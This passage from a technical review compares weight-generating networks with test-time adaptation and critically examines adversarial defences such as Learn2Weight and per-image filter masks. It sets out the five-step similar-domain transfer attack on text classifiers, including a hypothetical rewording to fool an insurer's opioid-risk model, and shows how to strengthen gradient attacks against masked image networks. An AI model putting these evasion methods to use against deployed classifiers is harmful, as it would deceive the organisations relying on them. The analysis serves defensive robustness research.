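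The training settings may explain this. All models used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Five passes through 3,000 reviews in batches of 16 make about 940 steps, and Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a directly learned classifier weight could move by only about 0.005 in total. Each generated weight is a sum over 768 intermediate values, each with a multiplier that moves at that rate, so the generated classifier could change much faster. Volk and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that on language inference unadapted T5 caught up with Hyper-PADA once the training set exceeded about 90,000 sentence pairs. On sentiment, the gap narrowed with more data but did not close. The same doubt applies to the weight transfer function for segmentation, where a better-trained baseline removed most of the benefit.

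### Weight diversity and the comparison with GPT-3

Volk and colleagues offer a correlation as evidence that per-example weights matter. For each held-out domain, they measured how much each generated weight varied across the test examples, then averaged over all the weights. Hyper-PADA tended to beat PADA by more on domains with more variation. The rank correlation was 0.475 across the twelve cross-language settings, but only 0.175 across the twelve settings where just the product was new.

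With twelve points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The measure of improvement is also noisy, because PADA did very badly in some settings. On German book reviews it scored 57.7%, against 77.1% for unadapted T5 and 85.7% for Hyper-PADA, so Hyper-PADA's lead over PADA there probably reflects a failed PADA run more than any benefit from the generated weights. The variation in weights was also not controlled, so a correlation can't show that it caused the improvement. Comparing Hyper-DRF with Hyper-DN is a more direct test, and it found almost no difference.

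They also tested GPT-3 (the Davinci-003 model, with 175 billion weights) without fine-tuning, giving it instructions and one worked example per label from each training domain. GPT-3 scored 75.1 on language inference, 5.3 points below Hyper-PADA, and 90.1% on cross-language sentiment, 5.6 points above it. The test data may have been in GPT-3's training data. Still, general models have improved greatly since, so the argument for using Hyper-PADA today would have to be its smaller size. The language inference version has 444 million weights, including all three language models it needs.

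### Giving an input somebody else's weights

*AdaCast* (Nallagatla, Jacob and He, 2026) is a cleaner test of whether the weights need to match the input. The researchers generated a LoRA adapter for each time series, such as a record of an electrical transformer's temperature, and added it to a frozen forecasting model. They trained the generator on about five million stretches of data and tested it on six datasets from outside that collection. Mean squared error averaged 0.2105 with the generated adapters, 1.0% lower than the 0.2126 with one static LoRA adapter trained on the same data. The frozen model alone averaged 0.2155.

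They then gave each series an adapter generated for a different, randomly chosen series from the same dataset. If the adapters were specific to their inputs, the error should have risen substantially. Averaged over three training runs, it rose only from 0.2099 to 0.2111, and on one dataset it fell slightly. The swapped adapters still beat the frozen model and apparently the static adapter, although the figures for those two come from a separate run. So on unfamiliar data, the generator helped mostly by producing an adapter that suited the dataset as a whole. When the generator had trained on the dataset itself, swapping raised the error more, from 0.1936 to 0.1977. A generator trained on one dataset can learn which differences between its series matter, and that knowledge may not carry over to new datasets. The two generators also differed in depth, which may explain part of the gap.

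Khan and colleagues, whose averaged adapters also worked on new questions, tested when generating weights is worthwhile. They trained on between 4 and 512 domains and counted the held-out domains on which the generator beat a shared LoRA adapter. The shared adapter was competitive when there were few training domains but fell behind when there were many.

A larger static adapter is no substitute for one generated per example. In *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), static LoRA did best on familiar tasks at rank 80, the largest reported, but on unfamiliar tasks it did best at rank 4. Rank-4 adapters generated from the instruction beat the best static adapter in all six groups of tasks, which differed in how much they overlapped with the training data. An instruction spells out the task, though, so this result may not carry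 over to inputs that don't, such as photographs or product reviews.

### Training on the test input

A generator learns in advance how to change the weights, whereas test-time adaptation changes them during use by taking gradient steps on the incoming inputs. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced one form of this, test-time training, in 2020. Because a test input has no label, they gave the network a second task that needs none, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated, and trained it on that task before it made its main prediction.

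Tent, also from 2020, does without the second task. According to *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), it lowers the entropy of the predictions on each incoming batch and changes only the parameters of the batch normalisation layers. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33. Tent therefore makes the model more confident, which helps if its first guesses are mostly right. MEMO applies a similar objective to a single input. It makes many altered copies, such as crops, and adjusts the network until it gives one confident answer for all of them.

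A network that answers "cat" with certainty for every image has an entropy of zero, so minimising entropy can push a network towards giving every image the same answer. Researchers call this collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested Tent on a stream of images with mixed kinds of corruption. Tent collapsed on both kinds of network tested, leaving them less accurate than they were without adaptation. Neither network used batch normalisation, so unreliable batch statistics can't have been the cause. MEMO did better than Tent but needed much more computation. In one test in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), Tent's accuracy ranged from 69.8% on images with altered brightness to 1.5% on images with added fog.

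Small batches also lower accuracy, since many of these methods estimate the statistics of the new data from the current batch. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested methods on a long stream of images with slowly changing corruption. With one image at a time, all the methods designed for such streams scored about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The best method reached 6.5% with two images and 25.6% with four. *CAMA* (2026), a method for models that match images with text, includes a correction for small batches, which raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 0.5 points with 16 images in a batch and 7.0 points with four.

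Adapting to a single input can still help a little. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) scored 43.5% with a batch of one, compared with 41.8% for the unadapted model. The method's score was almost the same with larger batches.

A trained generator avoids collapse during use because its own weights no longer change. It also processes each input separately, whereas Tent's updates carry over to later inputs, so an attacker who controls some inputs could affect predictions on later ones. But a generator can't learn from the inputs it receives during use, and it may produce poor weights for an input unlike its training data.

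### Predicted weights against gradient steps

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. Serebro and Riklin-Raviv (2025) did so in *HyDA*, using 90,570 chest X-rays from three datasets. They trained a small network to recognise which dataset an X-ray came from. They also trained a hypernetwork to turn that network's features into weights for the last part of the diagnostic model, so each X-ray gets its own weights. The table gives the average AUC over five conditions for models tested on one dataset after training on the other two. AUC is the chance that a model ranks an X-ray with the condition above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

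| Held-out dataset | No adaptation | Tent | HyDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| VinDr | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

HyDA did better each time, but Tent was a weak baseline here. It works by minimising entropy, which suits tasks with one right class, whereas an X-ray can show several conditions at once. Serebro and Riklin-Raviv point out this limitation. HyDA clearly beat the unadapted model only on VinDr, whose X-rays formed a distinct cluster in the features. This fits the domain-adaptation theory, in which choosing weights by domain works best when the domains are easy to tell apart. Serebro and Riklin-Raviv did not check whether weights for a whole dataset would have done as well as weights for each X-ray.

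HyDA also predicted people's ages from brain scans. On ten held-out collections, it cut the average error from 3.73 to 3.57 years, though it did worse than the unadapted model on two of them. In a test on two collections, generating the weights of one layer near the output reduced the error from 4.16 to 3.79 years, but the error was 4.17 when all three candidate layers were generated.

Reid, Chi and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *DA-MergeLoRA*. They trained one LoRA adapter on CLIP's image encoder for each training domain. For each new domain, a hypernetwork takes 16 unlabelled images and predicts the proportions in which to mix the adapters, column by column. The mixed model is then used unchanged on the whole domain. The rival method found the mixing proportions by minimising entropy on a few images. The tests used three *WILDS* datasets: photographs from wildlife cameras,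 satellite images scored on the region where the model did worst, and tissue slides from a new hospital.

| Method | Wildlife cameras (F1) | Satellite images (worst region) | Tissue slides (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on all domains | 28.9 | 51.0 | 89.8 |
| Plain average of the domains' adapters | 10.2 | 20.6 | 95.3 |
| Proportions from entropy minimisation | 18.7 | 44.9 | 96.1 |
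| Hypernetwork, no images from the new domain | 19.9 | 52.0 | 96.9 |
| Hypernetwork with images | 33.6 | 52.3 | 96.9 |

The hypernetwork beat entropy minimisation on all three datasets, by a wide margin on two. In the fourth row, Reid and colleagues replaced the images with a learned vector, so the hypernetwork used the same mixing recipe for every new domain. This barely lowered the score on satellite images and tissue slides, so the hypernetwork's advantage there evidently came from a good general recipe. On the wildlife cameras, removing the images lowered the score by 13.7 points and left the hypernetwork well behind the single adapter. That dataset has 48 new cameras, each with its own background and animals, so there was more to learn from the images. This is the best evidence among these studies that a generator can use unlabelled data from a new domain. But the hypernetwork used 16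 images to choose weights for a whole domain, so the result doesn't show that a generator can choose weights for an image from that image alone.

### What each approach costs

Whether gradient steps are worth taking depends on how quickly answers are needed. *Tempora* (2026) scored adaptation methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, taking into account the time they use. The model scored 61.3 with no adaptation. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, with no gradient steps, scored 77.2 at every time budget. On a graphics processor, Tent, which takes gradient steps, scored 23.5 with the smallest budget and 79.7 with the largest, so it beat the simpler method only when time was plentiful.

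A generator uses most of its compute in training. AdaCast took about 12.2 milliseconds of training time per series, compared with 0.39 milliseconds for static LoRA. Once trained, a generator needs no gradient steps to produce weights, although for some main networks the input has to pass through the main network twice, first to supply the conditioning signal and then to produce the answer. Khan and colleagues expect predicting weights to take considerably less compute than optimisation at test time, but they did not measure the difference.

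The two approaches can also be combined by using a generator to supply the starting point for gradient steps. *Microfitting* (2026) compared this with starting from a fresh LoRA adapter. On the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, both reached similar accuracy, but training from the generated start took one pass through the training data, while training from the fresh adapter usually took five or six. On the smaller Gemma 4 26B, the fresh adapter was still behind the generated start after ten passes. Neither test involved a change of domain.

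## How does Learn2Weight defend a text classifier, and how strong is its evidence?

Volk and colleagues tested their generators on unaltered reviews. *Learn2Weight* (Datta, 2022) combined a new domain with an attacker and proposed a weight generator as the defence. Its experiment is the most direct test of whether predicting a weight update for each input protects a text classifier. The generator raised classifiers' accuracy on the attacker's reviews from 34–40% to 74–84%.

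### The similar-domain attack

Most attackers need something from the model they want to fool, such as its weights or its answers to their queries. In the similar-domain attack, the attacker needs to know only what task the model does. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect labelled text from a similar domain, such as reviews of DVDs if the target model judges reviews of baby products.
2. Train a substitute model on that text.
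3. Run the substitute on more reviews from the same domain and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
4. Alter those reviews to make the substitute get them wrong.
5. Send the altered reviews to the target model.

This is a transfer attack in which even the substitute's training data differ from the target's. Datta gives the example of a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to predict a patient's risk of opioid abuse from their written history. A physician who wants the insurer to approve a prescription could train a substitute on other histories and use it to find a small rewording that lowers the predicted risk, such as changing "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence".

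The alterations come from the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack described earlier for images. A text classifier turns each word into a vector, and the gradient gives the direction to move that vector to raise the loss. Since an arbitrary vector doesn't correspond to any word, the attacker substitutes a word that lies roughly in that direction. In one of Datta's examples, a reviewer calls a film "clever, insightful, and wicked", and the attack changes this to "sane, thoughtful, and wicked". The baby-product model's score for the review falls from 0.61 to 0.34, and a score below 0.5 means a negative review.

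A reader can still tell that this reviewer liked the film. Other substitutions are clumsier, such as one that changes a child's age from "4 months old" to "4 weeks senior". The conference paper includes no human judgements of whether the altered reviews keep their meaning.

### What the attack costs the target model

The data are Amazon reviews from 25 product categories, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in each. In the main tests, the target and the substitute are both LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that processes text one word at a time.

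Datta reports the attack in one table and the defence in another, and the two tables match some scores to different attack domains. For the model trained on magazine reviews, one table gives 34.3% under attack from baby-product reviews and 38.1% under attack from book reviews, while the other swaps these scores. The DVD and book scores are also swapped between the tables for the model trained on baby-product reviews. These discrepancies are in the published conference version.

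The vocabulary figures show that the attack table, not the defence table, is mislabelled. For each pair of domains, the attack table lists the overlap between their words, which should be the same in both directions. As printed, it is 0.455 from books to magazines but 0.260 from magazines to books. If the labels follow the defence table instead, the overlap between magazines and baby products is 0.260 in both directions. Relabelling the book model's columns as DVDs, magazines and baby products makes every remaining pair match too. The paper's text also supports this correction, since it gives the book model's accuracy under attack from magazines as 39.8%, the figure printed under baby products. The numbers below use the corrected labels.

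The book, magazine and baby-product models scored 88.0%, 96.0% and 89.0% on unaltered reviews from their own domains. On altered reviews from other domains, they scored between 34.3% and 42.1%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

Some of this loss comes from the change of domain. The book model scored 74.5% on unaltered DVD reviews, a loss of 13.5 points, and altering the reviews took away another 35.0. Altering book reviews instead lowered its score by 35.5 points, so the alterations do about the same damage in either domain. The abstract of an earlier version of the work, *Parameter Adaptation for Joint Distribution Shifts* (Datta, 2022), describes the combination as a joint shift that does more harm than either change alone, which fits these figures.

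Datta also concludes, on weak evidence, that the attack works better when the two domains are more similar. For each target model, accuracy differed by at most four points across the three attack domains. If each test used 400 reviews, a fifth of a domain's data, chance alone would typically shift each accuracy by about 2.4 points.

The attack in the experiment is also easier to defend against than the one in the insurance example. The altered text still comes from the attacker's domain, so the baby-product model receives a film review, which a shop could reject by checking whether it is about a baby product. An attacker who wants to get a misleading toy review past the model has to write about the toy, and that review would pass the check.

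### Making the training data for the generator

A defender doesn't know which domain an attacker will use, so Learn2Weight makes artificial domains using only the defender's own reviews. Datta calls these perturbation sets. To make one, the defender runs the fast gradient sign method on the reviews, using the target model's gradients, and keeps the original labels. The strength ε starts at 0.9, compared with 0.4 in the attack.

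The defender then measures the transfer loss, which is the increase in the target model's error rate on the altered reviews. If the increase is at most 10 points and the new set makes the collection more varied, the defender keeps the set. Otherwise, the defender lowers ε by 0.05 and tries again. The defender stops when there are ten sets.

Next, the defender trains a separate copy of the classifier on each set. If θ is the original model's weights and θⱼ is the weights after training on set j, the update for that set is

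Δθⱼ = θⱼ − θ

Suppose the original model has two weights, (0.5, −0.2), and the copy trained on set 3 has (0.7, −0.1). The update for set 3 is then (0.2, 0.1). Each sentence in set 3 becomes a training example whose correct answer is (0.2, 0.1). The training data also includes the unaltered reviews, whose update should be close to zero.

The generator is a sequence-to-sequence network that takes in a sentence word by word and outputs a weight update number by number. Given a new review x, it predicts an update h(x), and the classifier labels x using the weights θ + h(x).

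Datta cites the weight transfer functions of Hu and Kuen as precedents. Like Wang and Hebert's network, Learn2Weight's generator learns by copying the weights of trained models. But theirs had 1,000 good classifiers to copy, one for each class, while Learn2Weight has only ten updates, plus the near-zero one for unaltered reviews.

The paper's text describes a new update for each review, but the pseudocode passes the whole collection of attacked reviews to the generator at once. If the experiments did that, the generator could base its update on hundreds of reviews from the attacker's domain, which is much easier than working from one.

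### The results

Datta compares Learn2Weight with three defences that produce static models. Adversarial training adds altered copies of the defender's reviews to the training data. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the first model's probabilities instead of the original labels. The third defence trains a single model on the same perturbation sets that Learn2Weight uses.

The table gives the percentage of reviews each model classified correctly. The columns after the domains show the undefended model on unaltered and altered reviews, then the four defences on altered reviews.

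| Target model | Attack domain | No defence, unaltered | No defence, altered | Adversarial training | Distillation | Static model, same sets | Learn2Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazines | Baby products | 73.9 | 38.1 | 63.9 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 79.6 |
| Magazines | DVDs | 66.3 | 36.6 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Magazines | Books | 67.3 | 34.3 | 65.7 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 84.3 |
| Baby products | DVDs | 62.4 | 36.5 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 77.4 |
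| Baby products | Books | 65.2 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 |
| Baby products | Magazines | 66.5 | 40.1 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 73.7 |

The most important comparison is with a static model trained on the perturbation sets. Learn2Weight differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways: it uses different training data, and it changes the weights during use. If its advantage came only from better training data, the static model would have done well too. But the static model averaged 61.3%, against 60.9% for ordinary adversarial training and 79.1% for Learn2Weight. Learn2Weight beat the static model by 13 to 22 points in every row, far more than chance would produce with test sets of a few hundred reviews.

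So something in Learn2Weight other than its data made a large difference. Volk and colleagues' Hyper-DRF, which also produced weights for each example, barely outperformed the version that produced the same weights for every example. Datta's lead is therefore surprising, which is a reason to look for causes other than weights tailored to each review.

### Attacks built with other kinds of model

Datta also varied the attacker's substitute while keeping the target an LSTM. The substitutes included the language network BERT, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a CNN, which slides filters along the text, and logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. The targets were models for books, DVDs and electronics, and each faced attacks from three other domains. The table averages results over the nine pairs of domains.

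| Attacker's substitute | No defence | Learn2Weight |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.9 | 77.8 |
| LSTM | 39.2 | 82.2 |
| GRU | 42.2 | 79.7 |
| CNN | 35.0 | 78.3 |
| Logistic regression | 46.2 | 74.9 |

Datta concludes that both the attack and the defence work whatever model the attacker uses, and the averages support this. But the defence works best against attacks built with an LSTM, the kind of model used to produce the perturbation sets. It works worst against attacks built with logistic regression, although those did the least damage to the undefended model. Learn2Weight scored lower against the logistic regression attacks than against the LSTM attacks for all nine pairs of domains. One would expect this if the generator had partly learned to recognise the word substitutions that an LSTM's gradients produce.

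Datta gives no error bars, but these results also give a rough idea of how much the figures vary. The book model attacked with DVD reviews through an LSTM scored 41.3% here and 39.5% in the earlier experiment, although the set-up seems to be the same.

### Does the generator do more than recognise ten sets?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Learn2Weight, so we have to judge it from these tables and from what it could have learned from its data.

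Every sentence in a perturbation set has the same target. In set 3, for example, a negative review of a pram and a positive review of a blanket both have the target update (0.2, 0.1). To predict the target, the generator only has to identify which set a sentence belongs to. All ten sets are versions of the same reviews, made by the same attack with different settings, so they differ mainly in how the attack changed the wording.

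If training minimises squared error, the best possible prediction is easy to work out. Let pⱼ(x) be the probability that a sentence x came from set j, given what its words reveal. The best prediction is the average of the stored updates, weighted by these probabilities:

h(x) = p₁(x)·Δθ₁ + p₂(x)·Δθ₂ + … + p₁₀(x)·Δθ₁₀

The unaltered reviews would add an eleventh term that is almost zero. With the eleventh included, the probabilities add up to 1, so adding the sum to θ gives a weighted average of the copies that the defender trained. An ideally trained generator therefore selects among a handful of stored models, or blends them, rather than producing a repair for the particular words that an attacker changed.

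The main test of the generator is a DVD review, which resembles none of its training sets. If the generator can't identify the closest set, it will predict something close to the plain average of the updates, and roughly the same average for every other DVD review. Learn2Weight would then behave like a static model whose weights are the average of the trained copies' weights. Such a model could be quite good, because averaging the weights of several models trained from the same starting point often improves accuracy. The static model in Datta's table does not test this possibility, because it is one model trained on all ten sets together, and its weights can be very different from the average of ten models trained separately.

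Two experiments that need little compute would settle the matter, but Datta ran neither. One would replace the generator with the plain average of the ten copies. The other would give each review the update generated for a different review, as Nallagatla and colleagues did for time series.

Related work makes this kind of shortcut more plausible. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied four methods that learn from stored copies of trained networks to produce new ones, and found that they mostly reproduced or blended the stored copies. One method, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that each represent a 3D shape. Of the networks it generated, 94.4% were within a distance of 10 of some stored network, while any two stored networks were more than 50 apart. Another method, p-diff, produced classifiers more accurate than the stored ones, but averaging 16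 randomly chosen stored classifiers gave a classifier that closely matched p-diff's output in accuracy and in the mistakes it made.

One of the four methods, G.pt, had millions of stored networks to learn from and still copied them, while Learn2Weight has ten. The comparison isn't exact, since the four methods were autoencoders and diffusion models that weren't designed to take a sentence as input. Copying would also do no harm if one of the ten stored models suited the attacked review. But if Learn2Weight does copy, its strength comes from the stored models, and the generator is a way to choose among them.

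### Scores higher than on unaltered text

Learn2Weight did better on altered reviews than the undefended model did on unaltered reviews from the same domain. The undefended magazine model classified 67.3% of unaltered book reviews correctly, and with Learn2Weight it classified 84.3% of the altered ones correctly. Accuracy was higher with Learn2Weight in all six rows, by an average of 12 points. A defence that only undid the attacker's changes should at best restore the model's accuracy on the unaltered text.

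Part of the explanation may be that the two columns cover different reviews. The accuracy on unaltered text is for the whole test set, while the attacker sends only reviews that the substitute classified correctly, which are probably easier than average. If the substitute gets 88.0% of book reviews right, as Datta's own book model does, then the attacker sends 88 of every 100. The magazine model gets 67.3 of the 100 right before any alteration. Even if all of those are among the 88, its accuracy on the selected reviews is 67.3 / 88, or 76.5%, which is still well below 84.3%.

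The same calculation gives the baby-product model a limit of 69.3% on magazine reviews, where Learn2Weight scored 73.7%, and a limit of 74.1% on book reviews, where Learn2Weight scored 75.1%. The magazine model's limit on baby-product reviews is 83.0%, above Learn2Weight's 79.6%. So selection by the substitute can explain the whole difference in some cases but not in others.

A stricter selection could explain all of it. In the caption to the example reviews, Datta says that both the substitute and the target model classified them correctly before they were altered. If the attack's whole test set met that condition, the undefended model's accuracy on the unaltered versions would be 100% by construction, and even 84.3% would be an incomplete recovery. Datta does not report the undefended model's accuracy on the original versions of the reviews that the attacker altered.

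Learn2Weight may also have made the classifiers better at judging other kinds of product. The word substitutions in the perturbation sets might have taught the copies to rely less on words specific to their own domain and more on general signs of approval. That would be useful domain adaptation, but it would have little to do with attacks. Running Learn2Weight on the unaltered reviews from the attack domains would show how large this effect is. If the magazine model with Learn2Weight also scored about 84% on unaltered book reviews, its new weights would be the main reason for the high score.

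The classifiers may also have had room to improve. Datta stopped training when the loss reached 0.5, which is high when always answering "50% positive" gives a loss of 0.69. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 61%. Such models can be accurate, but their scores lie near the cutoff between the two labels, so changing a few words can push them across it. In the four examples Datta prints, the scores before the attack were between 0.61 and 0.83. If the separate copies trained for longer than the original, some of Learn2Weight's gain could come from the extra training.

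### The same basic attack on both sides

Datta used the fast gradient sign method to make both the perturbation sets and the test attacks. The paper lists several stronger alternatives, including TextFooler, which searches for substitutions with similar meanings that change the model's answer. Datta claims that the choice of algorithm would not affect the attack's performance, but reports no experiment to support this. Even if other algorithms did equal damage to an undefended model, they would leave different traces in the text, and a generator that learned to recognise one method's traces might not respond to another's.

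It is unclear how closely the training sets matched the attack. A set qualifies only if it raises the original model's error by at most 10 points, but the test attack, at ε = 0.4, raised the models' error by 26 to 39 points on reviews from their own domains. If the defender applied the rule as written, the training sets must have been much milder than the attack, and the generator must have handled far worse alterations than it had trained on. That would make the result more impressive but harder to explain.

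However, the rule may not have worked as written. From the accuracies in the paper, the transfer losses between the domains should range from 13.5 to 29.7 points, but the printed values range from 0 to 7.9. Datta must have calculated them differently, and perhaps chose the perturbation sets using that calculation too. Anyone reproducing the method would have to guess which calculation to use.

Datta's attacker also knows nothing about the defence. The substitute has no generator attached, so the attack doesn't try to make the generator produce a bad update, as an adaptive attack would. Nor does the paper test an attacker who uses a similar dataset to build perturbation sets and train a substitute generator, which would require no access to the target.

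The paper's theoretical argument does not fill these gaps. Datta uses the domain-adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues to argue that Learn2Weight reduces the divergence between the attacked text and the model's own domain. But that divergence depends on the two kinds of text and the whole set of classifiers under consideration, and it is the same for every classifier in the set, so changing the weights can't reduce it. New weights might reduce the error on attacked text, but the bound gives no reason to expect they will.

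### Accuracy on ordinary reviews

Datta writes that Learn2Weight improves robustness without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy, but neither the conference paper nor its appendix reports the defended model's accuracy on unaltered reviews from its own domain. They report that accuracy only for the undefended models.

This matters because the generator runs on every input, without information about which ones an attacker has changed. Suppose 1 review in 100 is an attack. On average, Learn2Weight raised accuracy on attacked reviews from 37.4% to 79.1%. That gain of 41.7 points would add only about 0.42 points to accuracy over all reviews. If the generator's updates lowered accuracy on the other 99 reviews by more than about 0.42 points, the classifier would get fewer reviews right with the defence than without it.

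The training data include unaltered reviews with an update near zero, so the generator may have learned to leave the weights nearly unchanged for ordinary reviews. But an altered review often differs from the original by only a few words, and a mild perturbation set will contain many reviews that look natural. When the generator can't tell the two apart, squared-error training pushes it towards an average of their updates, so some ordinary reviews would get weights intended for altered ones. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy this loses on ordinary reviews, which would have taken one more column in the results. It doesn't give the clean accuracy of the three static defences either, so readers can't compare how much each one loses.

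### One output for every weight

Δθ is the difference between two complete sets of weights, so the generator has to output one number for every weight in the classifier. Datta's LSTM has 64 cells and uses GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. If each vector has 100 numbers, one of the standard sizes, the network would have 42,305 weights, not counting the word vectors. The generator would then have to turn a review of perhaps 20 words into more than 42,000 numbers.

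A sequence-to-sequence network avoids the enormous last layer described earlier because it produces its output a piece at a time, but this can be slow. If it emits one number per step and each step takes a millisecond, the update for one review takes about 42 seconds. For the standard version of BERT, which has about 110 million weights, it would take around 31 hours. Each step also depends on the ones before it, so early errors can spread to later weights. Datta used BERT as an attacker's substitute but never as the model being defended.

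Newer weight generators for text classifiers output far fewer values. *HypeLoRA* (2026) keeps the pretrained model frozen and generates only a LoRA adapter for each layer it changes. Its generator is trained on the classification loss, so it doesn't need a collection of trained copies to imitate, and the training signal can differ from one sentence to the next. A defender could train such a generator directly on altered reviews and their correct labels. However, *HypeLoRA* is designed to make a model's confidence match its accuracy on standard language benchmarks, and its adapters can be computed once in advance and reused for every input.

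## Do image classifiers with generated weights resist adversarial examples?

Images give a cleaner test of generated weights than reviews do, because the attacker's limit is an exact number and a pixel can be changed to almost any value along the gradient. But few of the generators tried as defences for image models compute weights from the input itself, as Learn2Weight does. Others take random noise, or a label for a type of attack or a training method, so any protection they give must come from something other than the image, such as secrecy or better training.

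### A mask for each image

In *HyperNetworks with statistical filtering for defending adversarial examples*, a small network attached to a convolutional layer rescales the layer's filters for each image. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of each channel of the layer's input. A layer with 64 input channels gives 128 numbers.
2. Feed these numbers into a two-layer network with half as many hidden units as there are channels, here 32.
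3. Read off the network's output, which is a mask the size of one filter with every value between 0 and 1. For 3 × 3 filters, the mask has nine values.
4. Multiply every filter in the layer by the mask, entry by entry, and apply the new filters to the input.

Multiplying the filter row (−1, 0, 1) by the matching mask row (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), entry by entry, gives (−0.9, 0, 0.3). With 64 output channels, the layer stores 36,864 weights and the mask network adds about 4,400. All the filters in the layer share one mask, so only nine numbers per layer change from image to image. The mask can weaken a weight but, unlike the generator in the toy review classifier, can't flip its sign.

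The mask network and the classifier learn together from ordinary labelled images, without any adversarial examples. An attack also changes the means and standard deviations very little at first. If each pixel value changes by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean and standard deviation of a colour channel also change by at most 0.02. The change may be larger in later layers, where the attack has already altered the features.

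Sun and colleagues tested the masks on ImageNet. The first two rows of the table give accuracy on all 50,000 validation images. The other rows cover 5,000 images that the ordinary and masked networks both classified correctly with over 90% confidence, so both had 100% accuracy on these images before the attack.

| Test | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with masks | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
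| Unaltered images | 71.2 | 73.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Strong random noise | 48.4 | 52.6 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| One-step attack, limit 0.02 | 10.5 | 44.3 | 28.5 | 42.4 |
| One-step attack, limit 0.1 | 3.5 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| Five-step attack, limit 0.02 | 6.2 | 37.6 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Random jump, then one step | 1.9 | 28.2 | 9.9 | 27.4 |

The masks helped in every test and, unlike adversarial training, slightly raised clean accuracy. This increase accounts for part of the gain on noisy images, but the gains under attack are far larger.

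The attacks were weak, however. Each of the five steps moved a pixel value by 0.001, so the whole attack could move it by at most 0.005, a quarter of the limit. The attacks also pushed each image towards the class that the network rated least likely, which is harder than getting it to choose any wrong class. Even the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 20.0% accuracy when the attacker could change each value by 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale. Longer attacks routinely reduce undefended classifiers to zero accuracy with much smaller changes, so these attacks clearly missed many damaging alterations.

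### Where the extra accuracy came from

Another experiment in the paper largely explains the gains. The attacker's gradient reaches the image by two routes. One runs through the features that the filters process, with the masks held constant. The other runs through the mask network, since changing the image also changes the masks. An ordinary attack adds the gradients from both routes. Sun and colleagues repeated the last attack in the table on ResNet-18 using only one route at a time, then tested the resulting images on the complete network, including the masks.

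The masked network kept 28.2% accuracy when the attack used the full gradient and 98.5% when it used only the gradient through the masks. When the attack held the masks constant, accuracy fell to 2.6%, close to the ordinary ResNet-18's 1.9%.

The masked network was about as easy to fool as the ordinary one when the attacker left out part of the gradient. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that the mask network helps by weakening the attacker's gradient. But the better attack lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 28.2% to 2.6%, so the images that fool the network already existed and the full gradient was a poor guide for finding them.

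An attacker can do better by treating the mask as a constant than by using the full gradient. The full gradient gives the best direction for a tiny step, but the attack takes a large one, and if the mask changes quickly, that direction can be wrong for a large step. Suppose a network computes x · m(x), where the mask is m(x) = 0.5 − 0.05·sin(50(x − 1)), and an attacker wants to raise the output by moving x from 1 by up to 0.5. The output starts at 0.5. The full gradient at x = 1 is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the attacker lowers x, and at x = 0.5 the output has fallen to about 0.25. If the attacker treats the mask as a constant, the gradient is 0.5, so the attacker raises x to 1.5 and the output rises to about 0.76. Changes in the mask barely affect the output over that distance, but they reverse the sign of the gradient. Something similar probably happened on ResNet-18, though the paper did not repeat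 the test on ResNet-50.

Misleading gradients can't fully explain the robustness, because the masks also helped against an attack that uses no gradients. This attack tries changes to small groups of pixels and keeps the ones that lower the network's confidence most. After 150 steps of ten pixels each, about 2% of the image, accuracy on 500 images was 51.8% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 75.2% with masks. The proposed explanation is that the masks shift as changes build up, making the attacker's earlier measurements outdated. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still succeeds on most images with enough attempts, and that the mechanism behind the robustness is uncertain.

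One learned mask per layer, the same for every image, would have been a useful control. If it had brought similar gains, the benefit would have come from training a slightly different network and not from adapting the network to each image.

### Estimating whether an image was altered

A generator could also make a simpler decision, whether the input looks altered at all, and switch on a prepared repair if it does. Zhu and Huang (2026), in *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models*, apply this idea to an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Their method, LoRD, has two LoRA branches that share the matrix A but have different second matrices, B and B′. A small network reads the output of the first branch and produces a number λ between 0 and 1. Leaving out a fixed scaling factor, the weight update is

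ΔW(x) = (B + λ(x)·B′)A

λ scales the repair branch, and the training loss pushes λ towards 0 for unaltered images and towards 1 for altered ones. The update therefore depends on the input, but only its size can vary, because B′A is the same for every image.

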